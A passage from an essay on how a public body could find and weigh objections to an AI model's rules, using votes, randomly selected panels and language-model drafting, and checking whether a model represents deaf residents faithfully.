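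Evidence is also mixed on whether a model can speak on someone's behalf, which is a different task from judging her objection. GPT-4o predicted ratings fairly well in the abortion pilot, but its average accuracy there is little evidence of how well it would represent people with rare needs. The design of *AI and My Values* (2026) suggests a way to check how well a model speaks for individuals. Participants rated answers that a model had written using their own past chats, a separate measure of their values, an opposite set of values, or a random persona, and learned which was which only afterwards. A public body could similarly ask deaf residents to rate several model-written objections to S1, only one of them based on what they had said. If they didn't prefer that one, the model shouldn't represent them.

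For serious objections, a randomly selected panel that hears from the people affected seems the best of the three. The panel can get facts from officials and use a model for drafting, but neither should make the final decision about who may be excluded from a service.

### Votes to find objections, reasons to assess them

A panel can't invite every resident to speak, but it can easily use votes to find the people it needs to hear from. In the constructed vote, four people did not agree with S1, 31 with S2, four with S3 ("be fair") and 12 with S4. Asking each of them why would take at most 51 conversations, or about eight and a half hours at ten minutes each.

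In a vote as large as the one on the public constitution, organisers couldn't interview everyone who disagreed. They could ask for a one-sentence reason with each "disagree" and have a language model group similar reasons. People would then read every group and a random selection of the original sentences, in case the model had put an unusual reason in the wrong group. The panel would consider each distinct reason once, however many people gave it.

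The number of people who give a reason is still useful. If 40 people say the assistant is confusing, the organisers have good evidence that it is, and on Scanlon's 2025 view the number may also matter in a close case. But the panel should first compare the objections without seeing the vote totals, so that a 96% majority doesn't make a deaf resident's problem look small.

Disagreement will not reveal every objection, so organisers would also need to contact disability organisations and others who work with groups missing from the vote. A language model could also suggest objections from positions that no voter occupies, and people with relevant experience could correct them. This is safer than using a model as a judge, because wasting a few minutes of someone's time on a bad suggestion is less harmful than a bad verdict that could shut a person out of a service.

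The body could test the whole procedure by adding rules with known faults, as it could with a vote. If the procedure failed to find the objection to one of these rules, the organisers would know they had missed a position. They could also give the same written objections to two panels separately. If the panels often disagreed about which objection was stronger, neither panel's verdict would deserve much confidence.

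Finally, the body should publish each objection, the alternatives and the panel's reasons, so that anyone with a new objection or a better alternative can reopen the case. A change in technology could also be a reason to reopen it, for example if the first town got the speech-to-text devices that the second town already has.
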